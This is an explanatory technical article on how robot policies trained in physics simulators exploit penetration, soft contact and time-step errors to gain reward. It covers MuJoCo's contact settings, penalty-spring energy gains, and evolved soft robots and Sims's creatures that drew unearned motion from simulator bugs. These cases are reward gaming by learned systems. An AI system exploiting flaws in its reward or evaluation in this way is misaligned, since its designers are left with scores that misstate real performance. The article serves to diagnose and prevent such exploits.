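# Robot policies that exploit penetration and soft contact in physics simulators

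## Simulated contact and what it means to exploit it

A physics simulator is a program that computes how objects move, collide and push on one another. Robotics researchers use simulators to train policies, the learned controllers that map what a robot senses to what its motors do. Most simulators let solid objects overlap slightly and then apply a force that pushes them apart. This overlap, called penetration, is usually harmless, but under some conditions a policy can learn to exploit it, for instance to gain speed or to move a part through a wall. Such behaviour scores well in the simulator but fails on a physical robot, because real solid objects cannot overlap.

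### How a policy learns in a simulator

Researchers typically train these policies by reinforcement learning. The policy tries actions, a formula assigns the result a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward actions more likely. Designers usually build the reward from several terms. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) used fewer than ten terms to train humanoid robots to walk. The robot gained reward for matching a commanded speed and turning rate, and for each time step on which it had not fallen. It lost reward for leaning, crossing its feet and issuing jerky commands.

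Training runs in episodes, each an attempt from a fresh starting state. In the walking task of Seo and colleagues, an episode lasted at most 20 seconds and ended early if any part of the robot other than its feet touched the ground. Within an episode, the simulator advances in fixed time steps, typically of 1 to 10 milliseconds.

*mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that a current training framework repeats. The policy issues a command, and the simulator applies it while advancing the physics by several time steps. The software then checks whether the episode should end (after a fall or a time limit, for example), computes the reward, resets any robot whose episode is over and collects new sensor readings for the policy. The cycle runs in many copies of the scene at once, and the paper's example for a walking humanoid starts 4,096 of them.

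Training a walking policy takes tens of millions of interactions, which would require months of continuous operation on a real two-legged robot, according to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025). The robot would also wear out, and someone would have to pick it up after each fall. Seo and colleagues trained their policies in simulation in 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card, then ran them on real humanoid robots of two different models, a step roboticists call sim-to-real transfer.

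### The rule for rigid contact, and why engines relax it

For two perfectly rigid bodies, contact obeys a short rule. The gap between the bodies is never negative, the force pushing them apart is never negative, and at least one of the two is always zero. With g for the gap and f for the force:

g ≥ 0, f ≥ 0, g × f = 0

Under the Signorini condition, a foot 1 millimetre above the floor receives no force. A foot on the floor receives whatever force stops it from sinking, whether that is 50 newtons or 500, and the floor never pulls on it. Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023) point out in *Contact Models in Robotics* that a graph of force against gap is infinitely steep at zero, so the gap does not determine the force. The contact solver, the part of the simulator that computes contact forces, therefore has to work out the force from the motion of the whole robot at every time step.

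Friction makes this much harder. Under Coulomb's law, the sideways force at a contact cannot exceed the normal force multiplied by a friction coefficient. Each contact point sticks, slides or lifts off, and different equations hold in each case. Which case applies depends on how the point will move, which depends on the forces, which in turn depend on the case. A robot with eight contact points has 6,561 possible combinations of these cases.

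Le Lidec and colleagues explain that the full problem is non-convex, so standard optimisation methods do not apply to it directly, and that it can have infinitely many solutions. For example, when a four-legged robot stands still on rigid feet, many different divisions of its weight among the feet would keep it still, and the rule does not determine which one to use.

Discrete time steps can also cause penetration. A foot that descends at 2 metres per second covers 10 millimetres in a 5-millisecond step. If it starts the step 1 millimetre above the floor and the engine does not account for the contact in advance, it ends the step 9 millimetres inside the floor. Some methods remove such errors completely, but Le Lidec and colleagues judge them too computationally demanding for robotics because they require additional collision checks.

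Training a policy can take billions of calls to the simulator, so engine developers have replaced the exact contact problem with easier ones. MuJoCo's solver assumes that contacts give slightly, which produces a unique answer but rules out a perfectly hard contact. PhysX and Bullet commonly simplify the friction law and then correct contacts one at a time in repeated sweeps, which they can stop early to save time. Sweeping works well in mild cases but badly in extreme ones. When Le Lidec and colleagues placed a cube of 1,000 kilograms on a cube of 1 gram, the methods that treat contacts one at a time reached their limit of 10,000 sweeps without finding a valid solution.

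How much these approximations matter depends on the task. Le Lidec and colleagues tested a conventional (not learned) walking controller for a four-legged robot under several contact models. On flat ground with good grip, the choice of model hardly changed the robot's speed. On rough, slippery ground, two approximate models, including the convex type that MuJoCo uses, produced clearly different speeds from the unsimplified laws. The researchers concluded that every existing method gives up accuracy, robustness or efficiency, but that samples of lower but controlled accuracy are still valuable for reinforcement learning.

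### Three engines

MuJoCo is a free, open-source physics engine from Google DeepMind, and its website lists soft contacts and convex optimisation among its main features. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot training data, reports that researchers use MuJoCo for locomotion, control and contact-rich manipulation. MuJoCo Warp, a version for graphics processors, computes the physics in mjlab.

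PhysX is NVIDIA's open-source physics engine. It is used in Isaac Gym, which NVIDIA released in 2021, and in its successor, Isaac Lab. *Isaac Lab* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the framework, lists walking, in-hand manipulation, grasping and industrial assembly among the uses of Isaac Gym. Docca (2026) reports in *Practice Makes Precise* that users of the new Isaac Lab 3.0 can switch between PhysX and a newer engine, Newton.

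Bullet is an older open-source engine that robotics researchers mostly use through its Python interface, PyBullet. They now use it mainly for quick prototypes and baseline tests, but some research groups still train policies in it. For example, policies trained in Bullet steer a robot arm to a target point in *Opto-Electronic Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Based on MZI for Robotic Manipulator Control* (2026) and coordinate the two arms of a space robot in *PPO vs. SAC* (2026).

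### What counts as a contact exploit

Penetration alone is not an exploit. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, notes that MuJoCo's relaxation does no harm in many tasks. A well-calibrated soft contact can model a rubber fingertip better than a rigid one. Policies trained in simulators with soft contact also work on real robots. In *MuJoCo Playground*, Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025) transferred theirs to physical quadrupeds, humanoids, hands and arms without further training.

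A contact exploit is behaviour that earns reward through an error in simulated contact and would not work without that error. If a robot's foot sinks 1 millimetre into the floor at each step, but the robot would walk just as well on a rigid floor, the policy is not exploiting the error. Exploits take three forms, which differ in what the policy gets from the error.

- Drawing force or energy from overlap. The solver pushes overlapping bodies apart, so a policy that brings about an overlap receives a push that no motor supplied. Simulated creatures bred by artificial evolution have moved about in this way. The extra force can also serve as grip, when fingers sink into an object and hold it more firmly than contact at the surface would.
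- Passing through objects. Here the contact force is an obstacle to the policy, and the exploit consists in overcoming it, by pressing hard enough or moving fast enough that one body enters or crosses another. A peg that slides into a tight hole where a real peg would jam is the standard example.
- Using contacts that someone switched off. Users can tell a simulator to ignore certain pairs of bodies, most often parts of the same robot, and a policy may then swing an arm through the torso. The solver makes no numerical mistake in this case, since it never computes a force between the two parts. The error lies in the configuration.

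Designers can also discourage overlap through the reward. In the mjlab task where a humanoid imitates recorded human motion, Zakka and colleagues subtract reward for self-collision.

Ordinary modelling error, unlike exploitation, hurts a policy that has not learned to take advantage of it. In *PGDG* (2026), a study of two-armed manipulation, a policy learned from simulated demonstrations and then handled real objects in 40 trials per task. The most common failure was the object slipping. *PGDG* attributes this mainly to differences in friction and softness: real cardboard gives way at its surface and edges, but the simulator treated it as rigid. That simplification gave the policy no advantage during training.

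The same solver fault can even count against a policy. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a robot that placed a can correctly in a basket. PhysX registered the can as inside the basket wall, although the previous physics step had shown no overlap. The can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second while no part of the robot touched it, and the benchmark recorded a failure. The episode passed when the same actions were replayed with the overlap removed over several steps. This was a solver error, not an exploit. If the task had rewarded throwing the can as far as possible, a policy could in principle have learned to cause the same event, which would have been an exploit.

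The source of an error is therefore not enough to classify it. *Physical AI* sorts the differences between simulation and reality into four groups: wrong dynamics, wrong sensor readings, training situations that do not match those the robot meets, and a definition of success that does not match real success. An exploit normally starts from wrong dynamics and may also show up as false success, as when a simulator counts an insertion as successful though it would not hold in a real fixture. The same may be true of an innocent mistake. An error is an exploit if training drew the policy towards it because it increased the reward.

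Exploits are not always easy to distinguish from the effects of a wrong parameter. If a simulator's friction coefficient is 20% too high and a policy learns a grasp that needs the extra friction, one could describe the result either way. Evidence that the policy had moved during training towards states with larger error would favour calling it an exploit.

*Physical AI* recommends a low-effort test for whether a behaviour meets this definition. Engineers replay a sample of successful runs with a smaller time step, tighter solver tolerances or altered contact parameters, and discard behaviour that no longer succeeds. The test may also reject a policy that is fragile but does not exploit the simulator. It can miss exploits that rely on disabled contact, such as an arm passing through a torso, which will continue at any time step until someone switches the contact back on.

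### Why optimisation finds these errors

The learning algorithm receives a reward without information about how the robot obtained it. A push from overlapping feet brings the same velocity reward as a push from the leg motors if both produce the same forward speed. The push from overlapping feet may even bring a higher total reward, because designers often penalise motor effort and rarely penalise penetration.

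Training runs so many simulation steps that a policy can learn to exploit even rare simulator errors. If 4,096 copies of a robot each run one 20-second episode with a 5-millisecond time step, the simulator computes about 16 million steps in total, and training repeats this many times. An error that appears once in a million steps would occur about 16 times in the first round. If it raises the reward, the algorithm makes the actions that led to it more likely, and the error becomes more frequent in the next round. Early in training, a person watching a few dozen runs would probably not see it.

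Which errors are within reach depends on the settings of the simulator. *Physical AI* names overlap, false impulses from numerical jitter and contacts that stick when they should slide as things that a policy can learn to exploit. It identifies four settings that decide which of them an optimiser can find:

- The time step determines how far a body can travel before the engine next checks for contact.
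- The collision geometry, meaning the simplified shapes that stand in for the visible bodies, determines where there are gaps or edges that the real object lacks.
- The solver tolerance determines how much error remains when the solver stops.
- The softness of the constraints determines how deep an overlap a given force can produce.

Changing any of them can remove one opportunity for exploitation and leave others unchanged. The survey describes all this only as a general hazard and gives no documented case.

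*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) measures the same process in a different kind of simulator, neural networks that had learned to predict the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, from recordings. None of the 10,000 recorded rows contained a fall. Policies trained inside these networks fell in at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes when real physics equations governed the motion. Training had settled in a region where the simulator was wrong and its errors increased the policies' reward. The policies' simulated states and commands lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of a policy that the network's original developers had trained.

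The error there did not come from a contact solver, so the result supports the general mechanism but not any particular claim about penetration. Engineers can usually trace an error in a hand-written engine such as MuJoCo, PhysX or Bullet to a parameter, a missing mechanism or a solver setting. An error in a learned simulator is harder to trace because it is spread across the neural network's weights.

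## Spring forces, time steps and gaits that gain energy from overlap

Early robot simulators often kept bodies apart with penalty contact, an imaginary spring and damper at each point where two bodies overlap. The deeper a foot sinks into the floor, the harder the spring pushes it out:

f = max(0, k × d + b × v)

Here d is the penetration depth and v is the rate at which it grows. The user chooses the stiffness k and the damping b. *Realistic Haptic Rendering of Interacting Deformable Objects in Virtual Environments* (2008) describes both as arbitrary and notes that b is sometimes zero. The law sets negative forces to zero, because otherwise the damper would pull back on a foot that left the floor quickly, as if the floor were sticky.

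A gait can gain energy from this contact law because the simulator computes the force once per time step and holds it constant until the next. In continuous time, no gait could do this, because the spring would return only the energy it had absorbed and the damper could only remove energy.

### Why a sampled spring returns too much energy

Builders of haptic devices have studied this problem. In a typical device, a person moves a motor-driven handle, and the motor pushes back when the handle enters a simulated wall. If the wall is stiff, the handle tends to buzz. Gillespie and Cutkosky, in *Stable User-Specific Haptic Rendering of the Virtual Wall*, trace the buzzing to two energy leaks.

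One source of extra energy is holding the force constant between samples. As the handle moves into the wall, the last sampled position is shallower than the true one, so the force is too low. As the handle moves out, the sampled position is too deep, so the force is too high. The person therefore does less work pushing the handle in than the wall does pushing it back out.

The wall also adds energy at its surface, because the handle usually crosses the surface between two samples. On the way in, the wall's spring is already compressed when it first pushes back, although nobody has done the work of compressing it. On the way out, the last push continues briefly after the handle has left the wall.

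Gillespie and Cutkosky demonstrated the effect with a simulated ball on a springy floor. With no damping and a time step of 10 milliseconds, the ball bounced higher each time. They add that damping would turn the growing bounces into a steady vibration, in which the damper removes energy as fast as the sampling supplies it.

### A worked example

Suppose a 1-kilogram foot hits the ground at 1 metre per second. The ground has a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, and there is no damping or gravity. In exact physics, the foot would sink 3.2 millimetres, stay in contact for 9.9 milliseconds and leave at 1 metre per second.

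Suppose a simulator takes steps of 10 milliseconds. At each step it computes the force from the current depth, updates the velocity and moves the foot at the new velocity. The soft-body simulator in Hiller and Lipson's *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects* (2012) uses the same order of operations.

1. At the start of the first step the foot is exactly at the surface. The depth is zero, so the force is zero, and the foot travels 10 millimetres into the ground.
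2. At the start of the second step the simulator registers a depth of 10 millimetres and computes a force of 1,000 newtons. Over 10 milliseconds, this force changes the foot's velocity by 10 metres per second. The foot had been moving down at 1 metre per second and now moves up at 9.

The foot arrives with 0.5 joules of kinetic energy and leaves with 40.5. A real spring compressed by 10 millimetres would hold 5 joules, ten times the foot's initial energy. The simulator adds the rest by holding the force at 1,000 newtons for the whole step, which ends with the foot 80 millimetres above the ground.

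With steps of 1 millisecond, the same calculation takes ten steps and comes close to the exact answer. The table gives results for several time steps, assuming that the foot meets the surface at the start of a time step.

| Time step | Deepest overlap | Speed on leaving | Energy on leaving ÷ energy on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 3.2 mm | 1.00 m/s | 1.01 |
| 2 ms | 3.2 mm | 1.02 m/s | 1.05 |
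| 4 ms | 4.0 mm | 1.24 m/s | 1.54 |
| 5 ms | 5.0 mm | 1.50 m/s | 2.25 |
| 10 ms | 10.0 mm | 9.00 m/s | 81 |

### The stability limit

For this order of operations and no damping, the time step h must satisfy

h < 2 × √(m / k)

where m is the mass of the foot. In the example the limit is 6.3 milliseconds. Above it, a foot that remained attached to the spring would swing further at every step, without bound. The 10-millisecond case lies above the limit and the 1-millisecond case well below it.

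A foot can still gain energy when the time step is below the limit, as the rows for 4 and 5 milliseconds show. The formula describes a foot that stays on the spring, but a real footfall begins and ends partway through a time step, so its timing matters a great deal. With a 5-millisecond time step, if the simulator first registers the foot at 5 millimetres deep, the foot leaves at 1.5 metres per second. If the simulator first registers it at 2.5 millimetres, the foot loses energy and leaves at 0.88 metres per second. A policy that controls when its feet land could in principle learn to time its landings to gain energy.

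The limit also explains why designers accept soft ground. Making the ground four times softer doubles the permitted time step, to 12.6 milliseconds, but also doubles the overlap depth. If the contact stiffens with depth, as when a ball presses into a surface, the limit also depends on impact speed, so a time step that is safe for gentle walking may be too long for a gait that strikes the ground hard. *Hidden Harmonic Structure, Universal Damping, and Stability Bounds in Nonlinear Contact Dynamics* (2026) derives a safe time step for contacts that stiffen this way from the collision energy.

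In the example, damping helps only when the time step is already short enough. With just enough damping to stop the spring from oscillating, about 632 newton-seconds per metre, and a 1-millisecond step, the foot leaves at only 0.16 metres per second. At 10 milliseconds, the damper adds 632 newtons to the spring's 1,000, and the foot leaves at 15.3 metres per second, faster than without damping. Damping also reduces the longest stable time step from 6.3 to 2.6 milliseconds. Haptic walls can benefit more from damping. In *Feeling and Seeing*, a wall that was stable at 1,000 updates per second became unstable at 250, but with extra damping it was stable at 100.

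Another remedy is implicit integration, which computes the force from the depth at the end of the step instead of the start. *An Unconditionally Stable First-Order Constraint Solver for Multibody Systems* (2019) shows that this keeps a very stiff spring stable at any step size but artificially damps the motion. In the example, a foot simulated this way with a 10-millisecond step would leave the ground at about 0.07 metres per second. A policy could not gain energy from that bounce, but it would train on ground that absorbs nearly all the energy of a footfall.

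In *Continuous penalty forces*, Tang, Manocha and colleagues address the energy error directly. Their method tracks the overlapping surfaces through the time step and adds up the force over the part of the step when they overlap.

Penalty contact is still usable. In simulations of breaking material, *The semi-explicit nonsmooth Newmark time integrator for robust unilateral contact* (2026) found that its energy error at small time steps was between one part in 10 million and one part in 100,000, and that stiffer springs gave larger errors. A method without penalty springs was far more accurate and took about one twenty-seventh of the computing time of the stiffest penalty version. The large gains in the table come from combining a stiff spring with a long time step.

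### Soft robots that vibrated across the floor

The best-described case of locomotion powered by overlap comes from artificial evolution, which keeps and varies the highest-scoring designs over many generations. In *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) bred soft robots for speed. They built each robot from small cubic cells, up to 1,000 in the standard setting. Muscle cells swelled and shrank by 20% in a fixed rhythm, and the other cells were passive, either soft or stiff. Each robot's score was the distance its centre of mass moved over ten muscle cycles. Each run had 30 robots and lasted 1,000 generations.

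Evolution shaped the bodies as well as the movement, and this turned out to matter because the simulator chose its time step to suit the body. Lehman, Clune and colleagues, in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts published in 2020, describe what happened:

- The simulator treated a body with more cells as less stable and gave it a shorter time step. Bodies with few cells got a longer one.
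- Robots evolved that consisted of only a few cells, and so ran with a long time step.
- Their lowest cells sank into the ground between two steps, before the simulator had detected a collision.
- The simulator then pushed the cells upwards to correct the overlap. The push supplied energy that no muscle had produced, and the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor.

The sequence is the same as in the worked example, except that selection also lengthened the time step. Lehman and colleagues do not explain how an upward push became sideways travel. An uneven body may have left the ground slightly tilted.

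Hiller and Lipson, who wrote this simulator, deliberately made its floor soft because a very stiff one would have forced a shorter time step on the whole simulation. They gave the floor the stiffness of whichever cell was touching it. They acknowledged that this allowed "significant floor penetration in some cases" but considered the resulting behaviour qualitatively appropriate. That may well hold for a robot designed by hand, but when robots are selected for speed, the rare cases where it fails become more common.

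The rule that Hiller and Lipson published does not quite fit this story, because it sets the time step from the stiffness of the bonds between cells and the mass of the cells, not the number of cells. It is also cautious, and would allow a step of only about 0.5 milliseconds for the 1-kilogram foot. Under that rule alone, shedding cells would lengthen the step only if the stiffest bonds were lost with them. Presumably, either the rule based on cell count was added later or Lehman and colleagues simplified the account.

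The team made three repairs:

- It increased damping for cells in contact with the ground.
- It raised the minimum size of a robot.
- It changed the calculation of the time step to reduce ground penetration.

Changing the time step addresses the cause. The size limit blocks the particular exploit that evolution had found, and the extra damping can absorb any excess energy that remains if the time step is short enough for damping to work as intended.

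The account is reliable about what happened, since Cheney is an author of both papers and the organisers of the collection describe its stories as fact-checked. But it includes no figures for the robots' speed, the depth of the overlap or the energy gained, so it gives little idea of how large the effect was. Another possible confounder is that, in one version of the experiment, Cheney and colleagues reduced a robot's score for every cell it contained, which would favour small bodies for an unrelated reason. The anecdote does not specify which version produced the drifting robots.

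The original study also lists a gait called "Jitter", which is easy to confuse with the exploit. Robots with this gait had long bodies and moved by bouncing their rear section up and down. The study's description does not link the gait to a simulator error.

### Sims's jumpers and twitching swimmers

Similar behaviour had appeared in the 1990s, when the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved creatures made of rigid blocks. According to Lehman and colleagues, some of the creatures bred for jumping knocked corners of two of their body parts together. In certain positions this triggered an error in the code that detected and resolved collisions, and the creature shot into the air.

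The jumpers fit the definition of a contact exploit, but we can learn less about penalty springs from them than from the soft robots. Taylor and Massey confirm in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* that Sims used penalty contact. But Lehman and colleagues attribute the jumps to a bug in the collision code, and do not say whether a long time step or a deep overlap contributed.

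Sims's swimmers exploited the simulator's discrete time steps without touching anything. The simulator at first used the Euler method, which assumes that forces and velocities stay constant during each step. Creatures that rapidly twitched small body parts built up errors in their favour and moved through the water at unrealistic speeds. Sims's published simulator used a more accurate method with an adjustable time step, and it shortened any step in which new overlap exceeded a tolerance. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims also points to a video of outtakes showing unexpected methods of cheating.

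Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and 2000 with a commercial physics engine. The engine resolved contacts with a constraint solver instead of springs and ran at a 50-millisecond time step. Although they limited the forces at the joints, some creatures evolved movements too violent for the solver, and numerical errors accumulated until their body parts flew off in random directions.

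Taylor and Massey responded by automatically counting the engine's warnings, stopping a creature's trial if the count exceeded a threshold, and monitoring for implausibly high speeds. They thought any evolutionary system of this kind would probably need such checks, whichever engine it used. Replacing the springs therefore does not by itself remove the danger, although their work is not evidence of a gait that profited from the error, since an explosion ended the trial.

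### Learned gaits on legged robots

Unlike these creatures, a walking policy for a robot with a fixed body cannot shed body parts, and it normally has no control over the time step. It can still change how hard, how often and when its feet strike the ground.

If each footfall returned a little too much energy, a robot that stamped rapidly would gain the surplus many times a second. In the example with a 5-millisecond time step, one strike yields about 0.6 joules, so ten strikes a second would supply about 6 watts. A foot vibrating against the ground could gain energy in the same way.

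A foot resting below the surface, however, gains no energy from the overlap, because a spring that does not move does no work. In the example, a 12-kilogram quadruped standing on four feet would sink about 0.3 millimetres into the ground.

*Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) reports that newer simulators moved from springs and dampers to rigid contact models to avoid the numerical problems that stiff springs cause. These models still permit some overlap, as the previous section explained. PhysX and Bullet can remove it by giving the bodies a separating velocity, so the spring calculation above does not predict how much energy a policy can gain from this overlap.

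Published evidence on learned gaits of this kind is mostly remarks and indirect signs rather than measurements. He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make the most explicit remark in *Agile But Safe*, for which they trained a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot to run quickly between obstacles. They trained it in Isaac Gym, with 1,280 simulated robots in parallel and a reward that encouraged high speed. The ground was randomly flat, rough or strewn with low blocks, with height differences that grew to 7 centimetres as training became harder. They say they varied the terrain to prevent unstable gaits that over-exploit the simulation dynamics.

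They do not describe those gaits. The problem could have been in the ground contact, the simulated motors or both. Uneven ground would plausibly help against contact exploits in particular, because it changes when each foot lands and therefore how deep the foot is when the simulator first detects contact. A gait tuned to one favourable depth would stop working. But the main text contains no comparison with a policy trained only on flat ground, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

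He and colleagues tested two other forms of randomisation. Without false distance readings during training, the robot sometimes trembled near walls. Without random disturbances to the motor torques, its head hit the ground while it was running. The researchers attribute this to differences between simulated and real motors.

Their policy also ran slower on the real robot, peaking at 3.1 metres per second compared with 4.0 in simulation. An earlier type of running policy fell from 4.1 to 2.5. Motors and friction also differ between simulation and reality, so these figures don't measure how much of the gap, if any, came from energy gained at the feet.

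Reward terms are weaker evidence of such exploits. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), a study of quadruped walking, gave large weights to foot clearance and to the time each foot spends in the air, so that the robot would lift its feet properly. It also penalised the force on the feet. Both measures would discourage a policy from stamping or from keeping its feet in the ground. However, the stated reasons for the force penalty are softer contact and less risk of hardware damage, and robots can drag their feet even without a simulator error.

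Overlap occurs in current tools. In *Isaacgym collision model penetration*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user of the training package Legged Gym describes a robot model that sank into the ground when its ankle joint could rotate, but not when the joint was fixed. Other robot models did not sink. The user suspected the ankle joint but could not find the exact cause. The user did not mention any gain in reward, so the post does not show a policy exploiting the overlap.

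None of these three sources measures the energy that a learned gait draws from the ground, although a simulator provides the data needed to calculate it. The energy is the contact force times the foot's average velocity times the duration of the time step, summed over all time steps from touchdown to lift-off. Fixed ground can only absorb energy or return what it has absorbed, so the total should never be positive. In the worked example, it is 40 joules with a 10-millisecond time step and 0.005 joules with a 1-millisecond time step. This calculation would be a more direct test than replaying the gait on ground of a different stiffness.

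## MuJoCo's soft constraints

At each time step, MuJoCo computes how the touching bodies would move without contact and how they should move to undo their overlap. It then computes contact forces that produce a compromise between the two motions, rather than using a spring alone. This leaves some overlap in any loaded contact. At default settings, an object resting on the floor sinks by 0.2 to 0.4 millimetres, which rarely matters. But the depth grows with the load, and a robot's motors can press much harder than gravity does.

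### From three accelerations to a force

MuJoCo's *Computation*, the documentation chapter on the engine's theory, describes contact through accelerations along the line that separates the two bodies. A positive acceleration moves them apart. For a single contact, the calculation has three steps:

1. The engine finds the unforced acceleration a0, which the contact point would have if the contact exerted no force. For an object on the floor, a0 is −9.81 metres per second squared. If a motor also presses the object down, a0 is more negative.
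2. It computes a reference acceleration, −bv − kr. Here r is the gap between the bodies (negative when they overlap) and v is the rate at which the gap changes. This is how a damped spring would return the bodies to the point of just touching.
3. It mixes the two, using a number d between 0 and 1 called the impedance. The resulting acceleration a is d parts reference and 1 − d parts unforced.

MuJoCo's *Modeling*, the chapter on settings, writes the result as

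a + d(bv + kr) = (1 − d)a0

The bodies' motion almost exactly matches the reference when d is close to 1, and the contact has almost no effect when d is close to 0. The solver prevents the contact from pulling the bodies together. The formula is only approximate when several contacts interact.

The springs in the previous section produce no force until the bodies overlap, whatever the motors are doing. In MuJoCo, by contrast, a contact with an impedance of 0.9 cancels 90% of a push as soon as the bodies touch, and overlap has to balance only the other 10%. MuJoCo's developers reject plain springs because a contact force that doesn't depend on the applied force introduces an error at every step, which the simulator is always correcting.

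The same model can be written as an optimisation problem, as Lee (2026) does in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*. For one contact without friction, the solver chooses the force f ≥ 0 that minimises

½(A + R)f² + (a0 − aref)f

where aref is the reference acceleration and A is the acceleration that one newton of contact force produces. A is therefore 1 divided by the effective mass, the mass that the contact has to move. Rigid contact has the same form with R and aref equal to zero. The term with R is a regulariser, a penalty on large forces that makes the solution unique.

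With the penalty, the solver applies only the fraction A / (A + R) of the correction it would otherwise make. MuJoCo sets R to A(1 − d)/d, where d is the impedance, so this fraction equals d. It caps d at 0.9999, so R never reaches zero. In Lee's example, a mass m starts on the floor with no overlap, and the floor pushes up on it with a force of mg / (1 + mR), slightly less than its weight. The mass sinks until the spring term makes up the difference.

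### The default settings

Users do not set b, k and d directly. They set two lists of numbers, solref and solimp, for which MuJoCo has these defaults:

| Setting | Default | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| solref: timeconst | 0.02 s | How quickly the contact tries to remove overlap; larger is softer |
| solref: dampratio | 1 | 1 returns the bodies without oscillation; lower values make contact bouncy |
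| solimp: d0 | 0.9 | Impedance when the surfaces just touch |
| solimp: dwidth | 0.95 | Impedance once the overlap reaches the width |
| solimp: width | 0.001 m | Overlap over which the impedance rises from d0 to dwidth |
| solimp: midpoint | 0.5 | Where along the width the curve bends |
| solimp: power | 2 | How sharply the curve bends |

The engine then computes

b = 2 / (dwidth × timeconst)

k = d / (dwidth² × timeconst² × dampratio²)

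MuJoCo keeps a contact's time constant at no less than twice the time step, unless the user disables this safeguard. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (Paulus, Geist and colleagues, 2025) gives the default step as 2 milliseconds, well within the limit. Lengthening the step to 20 milliseconds would automatically raise the time constant to at least 40 milliseconds, making contacts four times softer.

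MuJoCo normally averages the settings of the two bodies in a contact. Suppose a user reduces an object's time constant to 0.004 seconds to make it harder but leaves the robot's fingers at 0.02. The contact's time constant is then 0.012 seconds, and the overlap under a given load is up to nine times what it would be if both bodies had the harder setting. Giving the object a higher priority than the fingers avoids this, because MuJoCo then uses only the object's settings.

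### How deep a loaded contact sinks

When the bodies are at rest, a and v are zero and the equation reduces to

d × k × r = (1 − d) × a0

If the impedance is constant, d and dwidth are equal, and d × k becomes 1 / (timeconst² × dampratio²). The depth at rest is then

r = a0 × (1 − d) × timeconst² × dampratio²

Both a0 and r are negative for a loaded contact. The table gives their sizes for a damping ratio of 1.

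| Case | Size of a0 (m/s²) | timeconst (s) | d | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body resting under gravity, defaults, lower impedance | 9.81 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.39 mm |
| Same body, upper impedance | 9.81 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.20 mm |
| Link of effective mass 0.5 kg, pressed on a fixed wall with 50 N | 100 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 2.0 mm |
| Body resting under gravity, softer contact | 9.81 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 4.9 mm |

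The first two rows are limits, because the actual impedance is between 0.9 and 0.95 when the overlap is less than 1 millimetre. Solving the equation with the varying impedance gives an overlap of 0.37 millimetres. In the other two rows the overlap is more than 1 millimetre, so the impedance stays at 0.95 and the formula is exact for a single contact.

Under gravity alone, a body sinks to the same depth whatever its mass, because MuJoCo stiffens the contact in proportion to the mass. Extra contact points share the load, so a box standing on four corners sinks roughly a quarter as far as a body on a single point.

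A motor can deepen the overlap because it can add force without adding mass. In the wall case, the contact acts like a spring with a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, a quarter of that of the ground in the previous section's example, so every extra 25 newtons adds 1 millimetre of overlap. Lighter parts sink further. A fingertip with an effective mass of 0.1 kilograms would sink 10 millimetres into the wall under the same 50 newtons.

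A policy can therefore penetrate deeper by pressing harder, and at these settings it takes little extra force. The formula sets no maximum depth, so the overlap is limited by the strength of the motors, the shape of the bodies and any penalty on effort in the reward. If the task rewards reaching something a few millimetres beyond a surface, ordinary reinforcement learning could learn to exploit this without any rare numerical fault, since each small increase in force brings a small increase in depth.

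Faster impacts also cause deeper penetration, but only briefly. With the default settings, a body that hits a surface at speed v overlaps it by at most about v × timeconst / 2.72, ignoring gravity and the effect of discrete steps. At 1 metre per second this is 7 millimetres, whatever the body's mass. The 1-kilogram foot in the previous section sank only 3.2 millimetres into its stiff spring at the same speed.

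The default contact returns much less energy. In a simulation with a 2-millisecond step, the same impact sends the body back at roughly 0.1 metres per second, so it loses about 99% of its kinetic energy. The time constant is ten times the step, and the damping is strong enough to prevent the growing bounces of an undamped spring. MuJoCo's default settings are therefore more vulnerable to exploits that rely on penetration depth than to gaits that gain energy from the ground.

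Users can weaken this protection because MuJoCo also lets them set stiffness and damping directly. A damping of zero produces perfectly elastic collisions, and a stiff, undamped contact could again return more energy than it absorbed if the time step is too long.

### What harder contact costs

Contact can be made much harder than it is under the default settings. With a 2-millisecond step, the safeguard allows a time constant of 4 milliseconds, which would reduce the overlap in the wall case from 2 millimetres to about 0.17. Raising the impedance would reduce it further. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of robot hands and the simulators used to train them, therefore describes the depth of a loaded contact as a number that somebody chose rather than a property of the engine.

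Harder contact has two drawbacks, the first of which is greater sensitivity to timing. Paulus and colleagues threw simple shapes onto a plane in MJX, a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors, and recorded how far they travelled. With stiff contacts and the default time step, the distance fluctuated rapidly as they varied the initial velocity. They traced the fluctuations to the discrete time steps. When they let the step shrink automatically during contact, the error in a test with a bouncing cube fell by several orders of magnitude for the same amount of computation.

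The other drawback of more rigid contact is that it makes MuJoCo's optimisation problem numerically harder, as Howell, Le Cleac'h and colleagues (2022) explain in *Dojo*. They conclude that users often cannot remove the artefacts of soft contact completely. They were presenting a rival engine, so they had an interest in pointing out MuJoCo's weaknesses, but the two drawbacks explain why a user might keep a softer contact even when the real parts are hard.

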